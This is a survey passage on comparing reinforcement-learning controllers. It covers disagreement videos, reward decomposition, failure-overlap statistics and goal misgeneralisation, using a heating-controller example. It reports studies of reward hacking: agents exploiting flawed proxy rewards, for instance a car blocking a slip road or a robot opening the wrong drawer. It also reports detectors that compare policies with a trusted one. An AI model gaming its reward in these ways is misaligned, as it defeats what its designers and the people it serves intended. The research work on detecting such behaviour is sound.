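Amitai and Amir also considered ranking disagreements by how strongly each controller favours its own action over the other's. But two controllers can differ sharply over one action and still reach the same state a few steps later.

Adding the two controllers' values for each final state works well for finding the better controller, but it can hide a clash of priorities. Suppose A values its own final state at 0.9 and B's at 0.5, while B values them the other way round. Both states total 1.4, so the importance is zero, although each controller values its own final state 0.4 higher than the other's. An engineer could instead add these two gaps, which gives 0.8.

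### Two user studies

In the first study, 74 people watched agents play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points. The other two averaged 55,000 and 50,000, one because it had a limited view of oncoming cars and the other because it had half the training. Participants had to pick the better agent in each pair.

One group saw DISAGREEMENTS videos, and the other saw videos from HIGHLIGHTS, an earlier method that summarises each agent separately by showing moments when its choice of action matters most. The DISAGREEMENTS group did significantly better on all three pairs (p = 0.018 for the pair of weaker agents, and far lower for the other two pairs). Some HIGHLIGHTS viewers thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs.

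In the second study, which tested priorities more directly, 45 people judged which of two driving agents cared more about a given trait, such as speed or distance from other cars. Their answers were checked against the agents' reward functions. Participants did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS for one pair (p = 0.014), but mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS video of the agent trained to keep its distance happened to show it only in the bottom lane. On one question about another pair, they did somewhat worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though not significantly (p = 0.187). The agent trained to leave a gap ahead had an empty lane in the DISAGREEMENTS clips, so it drove fast and looked inconsiderate. The evidence for the method is therefore stronger for judging skill than for judging priorities.

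### From outcomes to statements about preferences

Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, collect disagreements in the same way but try to discard those that come from a difference in skill. They keep a disagreement only if it meets three conditions:

- The controllers' confidence in their chosen actions averages more than 0.8.
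- Their values for the disputed state differ by less than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- A's value for its own final state and B's value for its own differ by less than 0.1.

Two capable controllers can estimate equally good prospects, perform equally well by their own standards, and still take different routes. For each state variable, such as speed, a paired t-test checks whether their final states differ. A significant difference yields a statement such as "A prefers lower speed than B".

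The researchers tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into a lane beside another car. They compared a cautious controller, which had no reward for progress along the road, with controllers whose rewards differed only in giving progress a weight of 1 to 4. They also compared each of these controllers with another trained on the same reward, and with one that had a tenth of the training and never learned the task. The table shows how many disagreements passed the filter.

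| Weight on progress | Against the cautious controller | Same reward | Too little training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1,490 | 0 of 2,910 | 0 of 2,691 |
| 2 | 182 of 2,779 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,001 |
| 3 | 216 of 2,464 | 0 of 1,843 | 0 of 2,006 |
| 4 | 927 of 2,756 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

The filter gave no false alarms, even though controllers with the same reward disagreed about as often as those with different rewards. The zero in the first row is also reasonable, because the controller with a weight of 1 merged behind the other car, like the cautious one. The others sped up and merged in front.

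One of the resulting statements was that the cautious controller preferred smaller values for heading, speed and both position coordinates, and a larger steering angle. The rewards differed only in the weight on progress, so some of these preferences are side effects of merging behind the other car. The effect of the confidence threshold also depends on the arbitrary scale of the rewards. Doubling them all can raise a controller's confidence in one of two actions from 0.73 to 0.88.

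### How much each reward term matters to a decision

An engineer with access to a controller's internals can check such statements more directly with *reward decomposition*, which trains the controller to estimate a separate value for each term of the reward. On a mild morning, heater D's estimates for the next hour would be 0 for comfort and −0.5 for energy if it switches on, and −0.4 for comfort and 0 for energy if it stays off. It would stay off because the energy penalty for switching on is larger than the comfort penalty for staying off.

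MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended this approach to continuous actions and introduced the *influence* metric. It measures how much the direction and strength of the push on an action would change if one term disappeared:

influence of term i = λ × ‖slope of total value − slope of total value without term i‖

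The slopes are with respect to the action, and λ is a step size. Because the total is a weighted sum, the difference is the slope of the weighted term i. A large term can therefore have no influence if the controller's estimate of it is the same for every action. Dividing a term's influence by the sum over all terms gives its share.

Suppose the heaters can now run at any power, and the room is more than 5 °C too cold. Going from off to full power gains 1 point of comfort and loses w points of energy. Energy's share of the influence is therefore w/(1 + w), which is 9% for C (w = 0.1) and 33% for D (w = 0.5). With only two terms, however, the metric can be uninformative. If the values change smoothly and the best power lies between off and full, the two slopes cancel at that power, so each term's share is 50% whatever the weights.

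In one of the paper's examples, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. The reward for moving forward has more influence than the penalty for falling, except when the robot is about to fall into a pit and when it gets stuck. MacGlashan and colleagues interpret the second case as a preference for standing still over falling.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) found that bar charts of decomposed values helped people identify agents' priorities in a driving task (127 participants) and in Pacman (159 participants). The researchers set the correct answers for Pacman partly from the agents' values, which gave participants who saw the bar charts an advantage. The reward formula alone can be a misleading guide to an agent's priorities. In Pacman, a normal pill earned 1 point, a power pill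 5 and a ghost at least 20, but an agent trained on these rewards concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many.

People judge an agent's priorities more accurately from bar charts and videos of outcomes together than from either alone. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) compared an agent's chosen action with its second choice and used videos to show where each led, so the method needs only one controller. Participants judged 42% of priorities correctly from the videos, 45% from bar charts and 64% from both. A second study gave similar results, although just over half of its participants ranked the combination last.

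Understanding a controller may not help someone choose between controllers. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) gave people explanations that showed how altering a game screen would change an agent's action. These explanations helped people understand the agent's strategy, but did not help them pick the right agent for a given task.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Several later papers extend reward decomposition. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits expected reward by time step as well as by term, which would show when heater D expects the room to be cold. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite a reward function's code so that the function returns each term separately. *Strategy Masking* (2025) changes the weight on a term after training and lets the agent choose again.

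Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, propose measuring a pattern of behaviour as a number that an engineer can follow during training. For the heaters, this number could be the average probability of staying off over a fixed set of mild mornings, which is 0 for C and 1 for D. In a driving example, they measured a tendency to crash using six hand-picked traffic situations. They leave methods for explaining such numbers to future work.

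*IR³* (2026) infers a reward by comparing a language model's behaviour before and after tuning. To test the inferred reward, the researchers trained a new model on it. The new model's KL divergence from the tuned model was 0.024, compared with 0.046 for the original model. This is evidence that the inferred reward describes the tuned model's behaviour, but other rewards might have produced a similar model.

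### A preference or a mistake?

Suppose three of the 60 disagreements between C and D come from one exceptionally cold night. The room would be at 8 °C without heating, and D leaves the heating off. Ranking the disagreements by outcome could put this night first, and a viewer might conclude that D sacrifices almost any amount of comfort to save power.

D's other choices contradict this. Staying off in such cold makes sense only if w is at least 1, but D's behaviour on milder mornings put w between 0.4 and 0.6. D's training may have included too few such nights. Rachum and colleagues warn that a policy can develop arbitrary, even nonsensical, responses to observations it never encounters.

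An engineer who has D's reward function can test this by making D switch on for one hour and then letting it continue as usual. On the mild morning, D's reward is −0.4 for staying off and −0.5 for switching on, so staying off was the better choice under that reward function. On the cold night, the figures are −2.4 and −1.9, so staying off was a mistake. The rollouts have to be long enough to include delayed benefits, such as those of preheating.

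This test uses rewards that the controller actually receives, whereas Gajcin and colleagues' filter relies on the controllers' estimates, which may be wrong for the same reason the action is wrong. If D wrongly predicts that the room will warm up by itself, it can assign high confidence to its action and a high value to its situation while the room freezes. The poorly trained cars in their experiment had failed to learn the task at all, so the results don't show whether the filter would catch an error that an otherwise good controller makes in a rare state.

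Decomposed values can help locate such an error. If D predicts 0.4 points of discomfort but the room produces 2.4, the error is in D's prediction rather than its priorities. MacGlashan and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a controller for a simulated spacecraft. After touchdown, the controller's predictions of the landing reward stayed flat while the true expected return changed, because its observations did not include how long the spacecraft had been still. Adding that information improved the predictions.

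Changing the weights is another check. If the energy weight is reduced to 0.1, D should switch on during the mild morning. If D stays off on the cold night even with an energy weight of zero, it cannot be doing so to save energy. MacGlashan and colleagues caution that reweighting does not predict what a controller would do after retraining, because the values are still calculated for the old policy.

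A disagreement that comes and goes between neighbouring checkpoints is even weaker evidence of a priority than a mistake in a rare state. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that, in a typical run of the DQN algorithm on Atari games, a single training update changes the preferred action in about 10% of all states. Two copies of one agent saved one update apart would therefore agree less often than C and D do. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) explains that each update also shifts the network's outputs for states outside the batch of data it uses.

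Even a lasting disagreement may not come from a difference in reward. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) approximates policies with logical rules. In a game with two cooperating agents and an adversary, the cooperating agents' rules differed from each other almost as much as from the adversary's, although both had trained for the same task. The mild-morning pattern therefore has to hold across several training runs on each reward before it can be attributed to the reward.

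The most direct way to check whether D was poorly trained is to train it more, keeping its reward unchanged and starting many extra episodes on very cold nights. If D learns to switch on, its earlier choice was a mistake. If it still stays off after this extra training, and controllers from new training runs do too, the engineer should look for something in the reward that favours staying off.

A buyer without the reward function cannot tell from observation alone whether a controller made a mistake or did what its reward favoured. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent's behaviour does not uniquely determine both its reward and how it pursues that reward, even when the agent is observed in many environments. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this. D's cold night might be a mistake,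 or D might have learned perfectly from a reward that penalises running the heater in extreme cold. To choose between these explanations, the buyer has to assume something about what the designer wanted or how well the controller learned.

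## Do controllers that behave alike fail alike?

A building owner who worries about frozen pipes might install a second heating controller to take over if the first fails. The backup is useless on any night when both would leave the heating off, as heater D did in very cold weather. Counting such nights takes a lot of testing, because good controllers rarely fail. Comparing how the two normally behave takes much less testing, but it helps the owner only if controllers that behave alike also tend to fail on the same nights.

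### Measuring failure overlap

Two controllers that each fail 20 of 100 test episodes both have a success rate of 80%. To see whether they fail together, the engineer runs both on the same 100 episodes, with the same starting states and the same weather. If the failures are unrelated, the second controller should fail on 20% of the 20 episodes that the first one fails, so they should share about four failures. *Failure overlap* is the extent to which they share more than that. The phi coefficient measures it by correlating two series of ones (failures) and zeros (successes):

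φ = (both fail × both succeed − only A fails × only B fails) / √(A's failures × A's successes × B's failures × B's successes)

| Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Both succeed | Success rate of each | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 80% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 80% | 0 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 76 | 80% | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80% | 1 |

With 16 shared failures, for example, φ = (16 × 76 − 4 × 4) / (20 × 80) = 0.75. Every row has the same success rate, but the backup would rescue all 20 of the first controller's failures in the top row and none in the bottom row.

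*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compares image classifiers in a similar way. It applies Cohen's kappa to whether each answer was right or wrong, which equals φ when the two failure rates are equal. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in that case, kappa can be read as a copying rate. A value of 0.75 is what we would expect if the second controller copied the first one's result on 75% of episodes and failed independently on the rest. Copying would produce 15 shared failures, and chance would add one more.

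The measure is harder to interpret when the failure rates differ. If A fails 20 episodes and B fails five, φ cannot exceed 0.46, even if A fails every episode that B fails. If B never fails, φ is undefined.

φ is also noisy. Two unrelated controllers that each fail 20 of 100 episodes will often share from one to seven failures, which puts φ between about −0.19 and 0.19. Klein and colleagues found in simulations that the 95% interval for kappa was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. When they reanalysed published results on image recognition, the gap between people and machines held up, but many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

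### Episodes that are hard for everyone

Some overlap comes from the difficulty of the nights rather than from any similarity between the controllers. Suppose 20 of the 100 nights are so cold that every controller has an 80% chance of failing, while on the other 80 nights the chance is 5%. Each controller still fails on about 20 nights. Even if two controllers' results are independent on any given night, they will share about 20 × 0.8² + 80 × 0.05² = 13 failures, so φ is about 0.56 for any pair. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) makes the same point about comparing a vision model with people. Its kappa is a rescaled covariance between the model's correct answers and the share of people who get each item right, so it reflects whether the model tends to fail on the items people find hard.

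Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, the experiment found that similar errors often arose in independently written versions, so the assumption of independence is probably false. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software* models how programmers tend to introduce faults that make different versions fail together.

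An engineer could test whether behavioural similarity predicts failure overlap by training 20 controllers, with several seeds for each of several rewards, and comparing all 190 pairs. The engineer should measure behavioural distance on one set of episodes and failures on another. On the same episodes, the two measures would be partly related by construction, because two controllers that let the room freeze on the same nights also produce similar temperatures on those nights.

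For each pair, the engineer groups the test episodes by difficulty, measured by how many of the other 18 controllers fail, and calculates the expected number of shared failures in each group. If A and B each fail 16 of the 20 coldest nights and 4 of the other 80, the expected numbers are 16 × 16/20 = 12.8 and 4 × 4/80 = 0.2, or 13 in total. A pair that shares 16 failures has an excess of 3, down from 12 before the adjustment.

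The last step is to correlate this excess with behavioural distance across the pairs. Because the pairs share controllers, the p-value should again come from a permutation test, this time shuffling the controllers' names in the table of distances. It also makes sense to leave out pairs whose controllers have very different failure rates, because their failures cannot overlap much however similarly the two behave.

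The adjustment can remove too much. If all 20 controllers learned from the same faulty reward, that reward might make them all fail on the same nights, and the calculation would attribute those failures to the difficulty of the nights. The pool should therefore include controllers trained on other rewards, and preferably one that learned nothing, such as a timer.

### Different algorithms with the same bad habit

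The existing evidence covers only parts of this test. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) assembled agents from seven algorithms on 55 Atari games, with several training runs for each. On 13 of the games, they trained an image classifier to predict from one frame which algorithm had produced the agent.

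One of these games was Seaquest, in which a submarine shoots fish and has to surface regularly for oxygen. The classifier tended to confuse A2C, evolution strategies and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best of many randomly altered networks, because the three played alike. In videos of all three runs of each algorithm, the submarine dived to the bottom and shot fish until its oxygen ran out. Agents that had learned to estimate the value of each action played in a more sophisticated way. A map of the game states that agents visited showed A2C and evolution strategies in similar regions and Ape-X, one of the value-based algorithms, in a different one.

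These nine agents behaved alike and failed alike, but the two findings are not independent, because staying at the bottom is both the behaviour the classifier detected and the reason the agents ran out of oxygen. A harder test would compare the agents early in each game, while oxygen is plentiful, and check whether similar agents later lose in the same way. Seaquest also gives little evidence about whether agents fail on the same episodes, because φ is undefined if every agent runs out of oxygen in every game.

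The classifier confused the agents only some of the time. Its average F1 score on Seaquest was 0.88, where 1 means no missed frames and no false alarms. So agents can share a fatal habit and still be fairly easy to tell apart.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) offers indirect evidence from rarer failures. Random testing can miss a well-trained agent's failures, so the paper's method learns where related but less robust agents fail and concentrates the tests on similar situations. In simulated driving and humanoid control, it found catastrophic failures in minutes to hours instead of days. This suggests that the weaker agents' failures have something in common with the final agent's. But related agents share more than their behaviour, so the result does not show that similar behaviour alone is enough to predict similar failures.

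### Measuring distance from a trusted controller

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the reward given in training while doing badly on what the designer wanted. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately produced it by training controllers on a flawed *proxy reward*, then scored them on the *true reward*. Across four simulated environments, they built nine proxies, including the following.

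| Environment | What the controller chooses | A proxy reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration of a few self-driving cars | Average speed, in place of commute time | A car stops on the slip road so that motorway traffic need not slow down |
| COVID response | Whether to tighten, loosen or keep restrictions | Public health and the economy, without political cost | Strict rules before the public sees signs of infection |
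| Blood glucose | Insulin dose every five minutes | Health risk, when the patient's aim is to limit cost | More insulin and a higher total cost |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Movement and shooting | Surviving while shooting little, in place of game points | Usually more points as well, so no reward hacking |

Larger networks were generally better at exploiting the proxies. True reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and with four of these it fell suddenly, as the controllers switched to a different strategy.

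Pan and colleagues then asked whether an engineer who cannot measure the true reward could still detect the bad controllers. They trained policies of different sizes on the traffic and COVID tasks. One researcher used the true reward to label each policy acceptable or problematic, and they left out the ambiguous ones. For each task they chose a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network with an acceptable true reward.

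Their detectors compare the unknown policy with the trusted one in the same states. The unknown policy runs for 5 rollouts in traffic or 32 in the COVID task. At regular intervals, the detector gives the unknown policy's current state to the trusted policy and measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence or Hellinger distance between the two policies' action probabilities. The final score is the mean of these distances or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

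The table shows how often a detector gave a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Problematic / all policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weight on a term | 7 / 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed monitored only near the merge | 9 / 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
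| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 7 / 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weight on a term | 9 / 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost left out | 6 / 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The mean distances did little better than guessing when speed replaced commute time, although this is the proxy that led cars to block the slip road. In the COVID task, the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence did slightly worse than guessing. The range did much better in both cases. This may be because a few unusual decisions, such as tightening restrictions early, can change what happens for weeks, and a mean over 200 days dilutes them. But the range did about as well as guessing when the proxy monitored speed only near the merge. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and an engineer without the true reward would not know which one to trust.

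The small number of policies makes all these figures uncertain. In the first row, seven problematic and three acceptable policies form 21 pairs, so 81.0% means that the detector ordered 17 of them correctly.

A detector of this kind also responds to any difference from the trusted policy, including an improvement. The study did not compare the problematic policies with one another, so it does not show whether those with similar actions failed in similar ways. The flow controllers give reason to doubt that they did, since the two with the most similar actions differed in stability.

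### Should the distance be between actions or occupancy measures?

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that distance between actions is the wrong quantity to limit. They define reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, a reasonable existing controller such as a model of human driving. A proxy must have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a controller optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

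Average speed fits this definition. While people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The relationship breaks down when a car parks on the slip road, which human drivers hardly ever do. The danger therefore lies in states and actions that the base policy rarely visits, and an occupancy measure records how often a controller visits them. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

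where each gain is the improvement over the base policy in average reward per step, divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. The distance between the occupancy measures is the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ ρ(s, a) × (ρ(s, a) / ρ_base(s, a) − 1)

χ² is about 0.82 if the new controller spends 10% of its time on a state-action pair that takes up 1% of the base policy's time, and its time on all other pairs shrinks in proportion. It is infinite if the controller does something the base policy never does.

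With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward must improve by at least 1.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.5 standard deviations. With χ² = 4, this lower bound falls to −0.25 standard deviations, so the controller may be worse than the base policy.

They also prove that almost no penalty on action distance can give a general guarantee of this kind, because small differences in action can accumulate. In the glucose simulator, a controller whose proxy penalises the cost of insulin can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each dose. Its action probabilities stay close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

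They tested the argument by training controllers on a proxy reward minus a penalty for distance from the base policy. Three of the environments came from Pan and colleagues. The other two were a language model trained on human preferences and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy in the grid also rewards standing in a sprinkler, from which every tomato looks watered. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds (higher is better), using χ² for every penalty.

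| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on state occupancy | Penalty on state–action occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −2.18 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −10.68 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −54.7 | −47.6 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.07 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – | – |

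Penalising occupancy distance clearly worked better for glucose and the tomato grid. In the glucose and pandemic simulators, penalising action distance did not improve on the base policy. In traffic, the action penalty worked almost as well as the penalty on states and actions together, and much better than the penalty on states alone. A state-only penalty using KL divergence had a good median there (−1.34), but it was unreliable, with a standard deviation of 22.6 between seeds. For the language model the choice makes no difference, because each episode is a single response and the two kinds of distance are the same.

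These figures use the best penalty strength for each method. An engineer who cannot measure the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way, though the occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of strengths.

The case for using occupancy is strong when the aim is to keep a controller's average reward from collapsing, but weaker when the aim is to predict shared failures, because an occupancy measure does not record which episodes went wrong. Two heaters can spend the same share of time at each temperature and never fail on the same night, much as heaters B and E froze the room at different hours.

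### Alike until the setting changes

Controllers can also behave identically during training and then fail differently afterwards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

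On the training levels, such an agent could take the same actions, visit the same states and earn the same returns as one that heads for the coin wherever it is. No comparison limited to those levels could then show that one of them will fail when the coin moves.

Even the failure can be described in more than one way, since the agent might be running to the right or running to the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was by letting the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going right.

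Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found similar differences among agents trained identically except for the random seed. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, then tested each on the same 1,000 new mazes containing a green line and a yellow gem. Most agents remained competent, but many usually went to the line and others usually went to the gem, which would be a failure if the designer wanted them to reach lines.

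The researchers traced much of the difference to colour. A screen makes yellow by combining red and green, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line using either channel. An agent that relies on green can find a green line, while one that relies on red tends to go to the gem. In a related test, an agent's choice between red and green lines explained 56% of the variance in its choice between a red line and a yellow gem, so other factors mattered too.

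Such differences can be rare. Among 512 further agents trained to reach a white line, only one remained highly capable while strongly favouring a white gem over a yellow line. An engineer who compared a handful of training runs would almost certainly have missed it.

A same-state comparison could have exposed these differences if the state bank had included green lines or misplaced coins. The evidence therefore counts against using behaviour in the training setting to predict failures. It doesn't show how well behaviour in a changed setting would predict them if evaluators identified the right change to test.

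### Equally far from the start, with different outcomes

Measuring distance from a common reference point creates another problem. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) trained a robot controller to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Some training runs used Robometer, a model that scores a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. Others used the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. All started from the same policy, which opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of trials and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%.

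| Training reward | KL divergence from the initial policy, per decision | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 2.46 | +10.0 points | +10.2 points |
| Task completion | 2.33 | +14.5 points | +1.9 points |

Each row averages eight training runs. The two groups moved almost equally far from the initial policy, but training on Robometer greatly increased wrong-drawer failures and training on task completion did not. The same happened on a physical robot, where the wrong-drawer failure rate was 24.2% for policies trained on Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on task completion. The success rate improved in both groups, so checking it alone would not have shown the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

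Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to how Robometer scored the initial policy's attempts. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, but the average over all attempts was 0.32 because most failures hardly moved anything. Training makes outcomes with above-average rewards more common, so it increased both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

Two policies can be the same distance from the initial policy and still be far from each other. If the initial controller runs a heater at 50% power on average, and two new controllers run it at 70% and 30%, each new controller is 20 percentage points from the initial one but 40 from the other. The gap is larger in KL divergence. If all three controllers draw their actions from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, each new controller has a divergence of 2 from the initial one and 8 from the other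 new one.

The drawer experiment is a reason for caution about detectors that measure distance from a trusted policy, since policies at equal distances can fail in very different ways. It does not show that similar controllers fail differently, because nobody measured the distance between the Robometer and task-completion policies.

Divergence was a better guide to failures within a single reward. In another series of Robometer runs, it rose from 0.46 to 2.15 between the tenth and fortieth rounds of training, and the increase in wrong-drawer failures grew from 0.7 to 3.8 points. But when the researchers multiplied Robometer's score by that of a checker trained to recognise success, divergence reached 2.38 while wrong-drawer failures fell by 0.6 points. Knowing how far a controller has moved is therefore little help in predicting its failures unless the direction is also known.

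### From a shared failure to its cause

When two controllers share more failures than difficulty would explain, the engineer has a reason to look for a common cause, such as a reward term, a sensor or the simulator, but the overlap alone does not establish one. Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence that two systems use the same strategy. For example, two heating controllers may both let a room freeze, one because its reward penalises energy use too heavily and the other because its training included too few cold nights.

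Sometimes the cause is easy to suspect. In Riverraid, some of Pan and colleagues' agents exploited the same bug, which held the plane still at the start of a level while the game clock kept running. The agents collected reward for surviving without firing. Fixing the bug and retraining the agents would show whether they had learned anything useful besides exploiting it.

The drawer study tested a reward in this way. Training on a second visual reward model, RoboReward-8B, also increased wrong-drawer failures, so the two models plausibly shared a flaw. Luo and colleagues suspected that both rewarded moving objects that the instruction did not name. After each attempt in the simulator, they put those objects back where they started, re-rendered the images and gave them to Robometer. Three runs with this corrected reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. Re-rendering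 the images without moving anything back still produced the failure, so the correction worked because of the objects' positions.

The training data can also be the cause. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the CoinRun agents became much better at going to the coin in the test levels. This supports the explanation that keeping the coin in a fixed place had let them learn to run right instead of going to the coin.

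An engineer can begin testing for a suspected sensor fault without retraining the controllers. Suppose two heater controllers fail on the same 16 nights, and the outdoor thermometer never read below −5 °C on any of them. The engineer can replay those nights in a simulator with correct readings. If both controllers now keep the room warm, the faulty readings explain the shared failures. If only one does, the other has a different problem. If neither does, the thermometer may still be the cause, because both controllers may have been trained on its faulty readings, with none below −5 °C. The engineer would then have to retrain both with a working thermometer, using several seeds, and count the shared failures again.
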